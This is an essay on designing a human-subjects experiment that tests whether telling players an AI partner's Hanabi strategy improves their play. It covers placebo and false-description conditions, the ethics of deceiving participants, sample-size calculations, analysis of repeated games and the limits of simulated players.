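
The placebo is accurate but tells players nothing they couldn't assume about any competent partner. Comparing it with the true description of the partner's strategy shows what the information adds. A comparison with no text shows the effect of reading any statement, including any effect of expecting help.

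Such expectations can slightly affect performance. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told 64 people that an AI was adjusting a letter-recognition task to suit them, although there was no AI. People responded in 604 milliseconds on average when they thought the AI was on and 611 when they thought it was off. They were also slightly more accurate, even when told that the AI made people worse. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 people an ordinary computer mouse and described it as AI-assisted. People expected to do better with it, but their performance and their ratings of workload and usability did not change. Neither task resembles Hanabi, so the model study still needs its own placebo.

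The study also needs a group that gets no text, because a placebo text can do harm. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim a US state pension, with useful explanations, empty ones (the placebo) or none. In a later test, their choices were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after empty ones. The useful explanations reduced the error by 0.53 years compared with the placebo, but by only 0.35 compared with no explanation. The difference between the placebo and no explanation could be chance, but a study with only a placebo group for comparison could not have detected it.

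A study can compare a true description of the AI's strategy with an instruction that tells people how to play without mentioning the AI. If both raise the score equally, people only needed advice on using hints. If the description raises it more, knowing how the partner plays helps beyond the advice, perhaps because it is useful in situations the advice doesn't cover.

### When a false statement is acceptable

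Giving people a false description of their partner's strategy shows how much they act on what they read. If it doesn't lower the score, they either ignored it or quickly saw that it was wrong. A true description would then probably have little effect too, or its effect would come from something other than its content.

The false text shouldn't serve as the baseline for the true one, because it harms teamwork and so makes the true text look better. Shymanski and colleagues also consider false explanations separate from placebos and generally unsuitable as a baseline. The random arrows that Wang and colleagues used in Overcooked were closer to a false statement than to an empty one.

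The design should also keep the wording of the statement from affecting the result. In every group, half of the players can have a partner that uses numbers where the other half's partner uses colours. The texts are changed to match, so a sentence that is false for one half is true for the other.

Researchers who lie to participants need a good reason and approval from an ethics committee. In a card game the harm is small if the people who read the false text don't earn less because of it. The researchers should reveal the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their data. Kloft and colleagues did this by explaining the sham AI and then asking for consent a second time.

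One game with the false text is enough. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) warns that results become hard to interpret when participants are told one thing and then see another. By the second game, a low score could mean either that participants still believed the text or that they no longer believed anything the researchers told them.

### Separating the statement from the partner

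People might find a partner with a clear rule easier to play with even if they don't know the rule, and a description might also help them play with a partner whose habits are messier. To separate these effects, the study needs a second partner, trained by ordinary self-play, and an equally short description of how it plays. Half of the people play with each partner, and within each half some read the true description and others read the placebo.

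The scores in this table are invented.

| Partner | Placebo | True description | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10 | 15 | 5 |

In this example, a true description adds 5 points with the ordinary partner and 8 with the clear-rule partner. A researcher who compared only the 17 with the 10 would find a gain of 7 points but couldn't tell how much of it came from the description.

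### Why the same person can't play both ways

Comparing the same players with and without the statement is usually more precise than comparing separate groups, because it removes differences in skill. But players can't forget a rule once they have read it, so those who are told the rule in their first game may also use it in the second, where it isn't stated.

Randomizing the order of the games balances the effects of practice, which can be large. In Kloft and colleagues' experiment, people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first, a difference about three times the effect of the sham AI. However, random order does not stop people from remembering the rule.

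Alternatively, all players can play two games with the AI first, before reading anything about its strategy. Half then read the description and half read the placebo, and the researchers compare how much each group improves. Without the placebo group, they would mistake improvement from practice for an effect of the description. This design answers a narrower question, because players may have worked out much of the AI's rule during the first two games.

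Even a first attempt without help can change what people do later. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with a chatbot, had some participants try each question alone before asking the AI and let others go straight to the AI. Having people try alone first measured the AI's contribution more precisely, but letting them go straight to the AI was closer to everyday use. The researchers used both arrangements to check whether the first attempt made a difference.

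The best way to study first-meeting play is to compare different people. Everyone can still play one warm-up game with a neutral partner, such as a bot that plays only cards that are certain to be safe. This game measures each person's skill without teaching them anything about their next partner. The computer then randomly assigns each person a text.

Luck also affects scores, because some shuffles of a Hanabi deck make a perfect score impossible. The study can use each set of shuffles once in every group, as bridge tournaments do with their deals, so that no group gets easier cards.

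### Early and late games

Each person plays four games with the same partner. Averaging the four games could hide the effect of the statement, as these invented scores show.

| Text | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 9 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 13.25 |
| True description | 17 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 17.5 |

The description adds 4.25 points on average, but 8 in the first game and only 1 in the last. It mostly helps people by telling them a rule they would otherwise work out for themselves. The plan should therefore include separate comparisons for the first and last games.

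After the last game, people who never saw the description can write down how they think the AI uses hints. If most of them get it right, the description only helped the other group learn faster. If few do, the description gave that group information that most people could not learn in four games.

### Checking what happened during the games

Researchers can more easily explain a gain, or the lack of one, if they know whether the statement had a realistic chance of helping. They can use the simple model of a statement's value to decide what to measure.

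A pilot study can estimate *p*, the chance that people would match the AI's convention without being told about it. A separate group looks at Hanabi positions in which the AI has just given a colour hint, and says what they would do. If the convention is that a colour hint means "play this card", and nine out of ten people would play it anyway, describing the convention can add little. The main participants shouldn't answer these questions before they play, because the questions would draw their attention to hints.

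In the model, *q* is the chance that the statement is right. The researchers should measure it in games with people by counting how often the AI plays a card after someone marks it with a colour. If a pilot shows that the AI plays only the newest of the marked cards, as the 2023 agents tended to, the researchers would have to add that to the statement before the main study.

Whether people follow the statement, *f*, depends first on whether they have taken it in, and many people evidently skim a text unless something makes them read it. In a second experiment by Kloft and colleagues, 90 people read that an AI would make them perform worse. Those who had to answer every question about the text correctly before continuing expected only about 3 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it, while those who didn't have to still expected about 20 more.

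Players should answer a few questions about the text they read, whether the statement or the placebo, and reread it until they answer correctly. The placebo questions should be as difficult as the statement questions, or the placebo group will get less practice in paying attention. The researchers should keep everyone in the analysis, including people who needed several tries. If they dropped those people and one text was harder than the other, the groups would no longer be comparable.

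The records of play then show whether people used what they had understood. For this AI, the measure is how often the cards people marked with a colour were playable. The records also show which player made each failed play.

Finally, the study must leave people room to improve. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* reports that researchers rarely compare people's performance with the best anyone could have achieved. In the model study, a program that follows the description exactly can play a thousand games with the AI to provide a benchmark. If it scores 20 and people with the placebo already score 19, a small gain is weak evidence about whether statements work.

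### Why asking people if the statement helped is unreliable

Hu and Sadigh's players mostly agreed that the instruction had helped them, but people tend to agree when asked a question like this. Having just read the researcher's text, they can tell which answer the researcher hopes for, and they lose nothing by giving it. They also can't know how they would have played without the text, so they may judge it by how the game went.

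Shymanski and colleagues asked participants almost the same question, and the ratings didn't differ clearly between useful and empty explanations (*p* = 0.09). Participants with smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful, whichever kind they had read (*r* = −0.32 between error and rating).

People may rate a description of the AI's strategy highly just to please the researcher. The simplest remedy is to ask the placebo group for ratings too. If people who read the true description rate it 6.2 out of 7 and people who read the placebo rate it 5.8, most of the approval has nothing to do with the information. Asking people to predict the AI's next move is better still, because wanting to please the researcher doesn't help them predict correctly.

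It is less clear that players would change how they play to suit the researcher. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with more than 12,000 people in which telling participants the hypothesis did not alter the results. The same study takes two simple precautions that would also suit a Hanabi study. It describes its purpose to volunteers in true but general terms, and asks them at the end what they think it was about. *How Participants Respond to Computer Delays* (2024) collected such guesses from 79 people, repeated its analyses as a check, and found much the same results.

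### How many people the study needs

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose *n* people in each of two groups play one game, and scores within a group have a standard deviation of *σ*. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). For 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). If *d* is the true difference divided by *σ*, this gives

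*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*².

The standard errors that Hu and Sadigh report imply standard deviations of about 10 points without the rule and 7 with it. It is safer to assume 10 for both groups. A gain of 5 points is then an effect size (*d*) of 0.5, and detecting it requires 64 people in each group.

Letting each person play several games reduces this number, but four games by one person tell less than four games by four people. A skilled player will tend to do well in all of them. If *ρ* is the correlation between two games by the same person, the variance of a person's average over *k* games is the variance of one game multiplied by

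(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*.

If each person plays four games and their scores correlate at 0.4 between games, averaging the scores reduces the variance to (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 0.55 of its single-game value, so each group needs about 36 people instead of 64.

| True gain | *d* | People per group, one game each | People per group, four games each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.3 | 178 | 98 |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 64 | 36 |
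| 8 points | 0.8 | 25 | 14 |
| 11 points | 1.1 | 14 | 8 |

The last row shows that a gain as large as the one in 2023 would be easy to confirm. The smallest groups would need another person or two, because the formula slightly underestimates the number they require. But the true gain may be much smaller, so planning for 11 would be unwise.

The correlation of 0.4 between a person's scores is an assumption that researchers should check in a pilot study. If it were 0.6, each group would need 45 people instead of 36. At 0.4, having each person play ten games would still require 30 people per group, and no number of games could reduce that below 26. Adjusting for the warm-up game score may help more. If that score also has a correlation of 0.4 with each later score, the adjustment would reduce the group size from 36 to about 25.

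A study needs more people to compare two gains than to measure one. To detect that a statement adds 5 points more with one partner than with the other, it needs 72 people in each of the four groups instead of 36. *Bloom* (2025), a study of behaviour change with a language model, reports a similar limitation. Its 54 participants were enough to detect moderate improvements within people, but not small or moderate differences between conditions. Analysing how those differences changed over time would have required even more participants.

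These numbers are large for the field. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a review of user studies at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, in which the median sample was 20 people. In *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), the researchers calculated that with 25 participants, their experiments would clearly support one of their main hypotheses only 41% of the time.

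Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. With ten people per group and one game each, a true gain of 5 points would reach significance less than a fifth of the time, and only if the observed gain was at least 9.4 points, nearly twice the true one. If money is short, dropping the false description or the second partner is better than shrinking every group.

### Analysing repeated games

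If 36 people per group play four games each, there are 144 games per group. Treating these games as independent results gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for the difference between groups, but the correct figure is about 1.7. With the smaller figure, a study of a statement that had no effect would find a significant difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

The simplest solution is to average each person's four games and analyse the averages. A mixed model does the same job and can also track learning:

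*y*ᵢⱼ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*D*ᵢ + *β*₂*g*ⱼ + *β*₃*D*ᵢ*g*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

- *y*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s score in game *j*.
- *D*ᵢ is 1 if the person read the true description and 0 if they read the placebo.
- *g*ⱼ is the number of earlier games with this partner, from 0 to 3.
- *u*ᵢ is how far the person's general level is above or below average.
- *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else that affects a single game, including luck.

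The term *u*ᵢ accounts for the similarity between one person's games. *β*₁ is the statement's effect in the first game, and *β*₃ is how much that effect changes with each further game. If *β*₁ is positive and *β*₃ is negative, the statement helped in the first game and helped less in later ones.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) uses models of this kind for repeated judgments of the same 60 test cases. It also points out that a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. In the model study, an observed difference of exactly zero over the four games would give a 95% interval of about −3.4 to 3.4 points, which would rule out a gain of 5 points but not one of 2. To claim that a statement makes no practical difference, researchers should say beforehand how small a difference they would ignore and recruit enough people to rule out anything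 larger.

### Choosing outcomes and subgroups in advance

Researchers can measure many outcomes in Hanabi, such as strict or partial scores, lost games, failed plays and answers to several questionnaires. If a statement had no effect and they tested five unrelated outcomes, they would have a 23% chance of at least one significant result. Before collecting data, they should publish a plan that names one main outcome and one main comparison. A sensible choice is to compare the average strict score over four games between the true description and the placebo. The other results can suggest ideas for later studies.

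Researchers can still change a study plan after publishing it, but readers can see what changed. Kloft and colleagues registered their plan in advance and listed each departure from it in a table. Dizdarević and colleagues set a stricter rule for AI agents in their Hanabi benchmark. Developers must register before testing an agent and then get a single run of 1,000 games, so they can't repeat the test until they get a good score.

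In their Minecraft study, Paleja and colleagues separated novices from experts only after seeing the data. It would be better to define experience beforehand, for example as more than 20 games of Hanabi, and randomly assign texts within each experience level.

The analysis must compare the gains of experienced players and beginners directly. Suppose experienced players gain 6 points and beginners 3, each with a standard error of 2.5. The difference between the gains is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.40). These results therefore don't show that statements help only experienced players, even though the experienced players' gain is significant (*p* = 0.02) and the beginners' gain is not (*p* = 0.23).

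### Who should take part

The result will depend on what players already know. Regular players on hanab.live share published conventions and have little room to improve. In the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released from that site, the average score was 23.37 and the median was 24. Complete beginners could improve much more, but they may lose because they misunderstand the game. The most informative group for a first study is probably people who have played a few games but never learned a set of conventions.

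Experience can matter as much in Overcooked. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that AI agents generally scored lower with the 40 human participants than with other AI agents, and attributes this to differences in how well the participants knew the game.

Other researchers can use the result only if they know exactly who was told what. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on people working with AI and found that only 20 specified who could see the AI's output. Hughes and Habli offer a checklist covering how many people and AIs are in the team, what each does and how they interact. Researchers studying stated strategies should also report the full wording of every text, when each player saw it, whether the AI received it too, and the exact version of the AI.

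### Why simulated players can't settle the question

Most of the simulated humans in this field can't replace the 36 people in each group, even though they could easily play 36,000 games. They are networks trained to imitate records of play, and they can't process text, so they can't respond to a stated strategy.

Simulated humans aren't a perfect substitute even for people who are told nothing. Dizdarević and colleagues trained theirs on more than 100,000 two-player games of Hanabi. In games the networks hadn't seen, their first choice matched the human player's move 63% of the time. Several moves are often reasonable in Hanabi, so this is better than it sounds, but the researchers say that the ultimate test requires games with people. An AI can also learn to take advantage of a simulated human. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) doesn't test methods with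 a simulated human they were trained with, because their scores wouldn't reflect how they play with real people.

Tests with simulated humans and tests with real people can give different results. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a new Overcooked agent clearly beat the best earlier method in both kitchens when paired with a simulated human. With 40 real people, it was 38% better in one kitchen and not significantly different in the other.

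Language models are probably poor substitutes for human participants in this study because they read the statement too well. The current models that Chirra and colleagues tested could follow written Hanabi conventions that many people would skim or forget. In the simple model of a statement's value, their *f* is probably close to 1 and their *c* close to 0, but the study is meant to measure these values for people. Researchers can also prompt language models to imitate people, but *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a wide range of results when such imitations are compared with human answers. Researchers would still need human results to know whether the imitation was good enough for this question.

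Simulations are more useful before the study starts. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes having language models take a draft study, then reading their reasoning to find questions that people might interpret in different ways. For the Hanabi study, this could show that "ready to play" is ambiguous, or that the placebo accidentally reveals part of the rule. Networks that imitate people could also play thousands of games with the AI to check how often it follows its stated rule when its partner gives hints the way people do.
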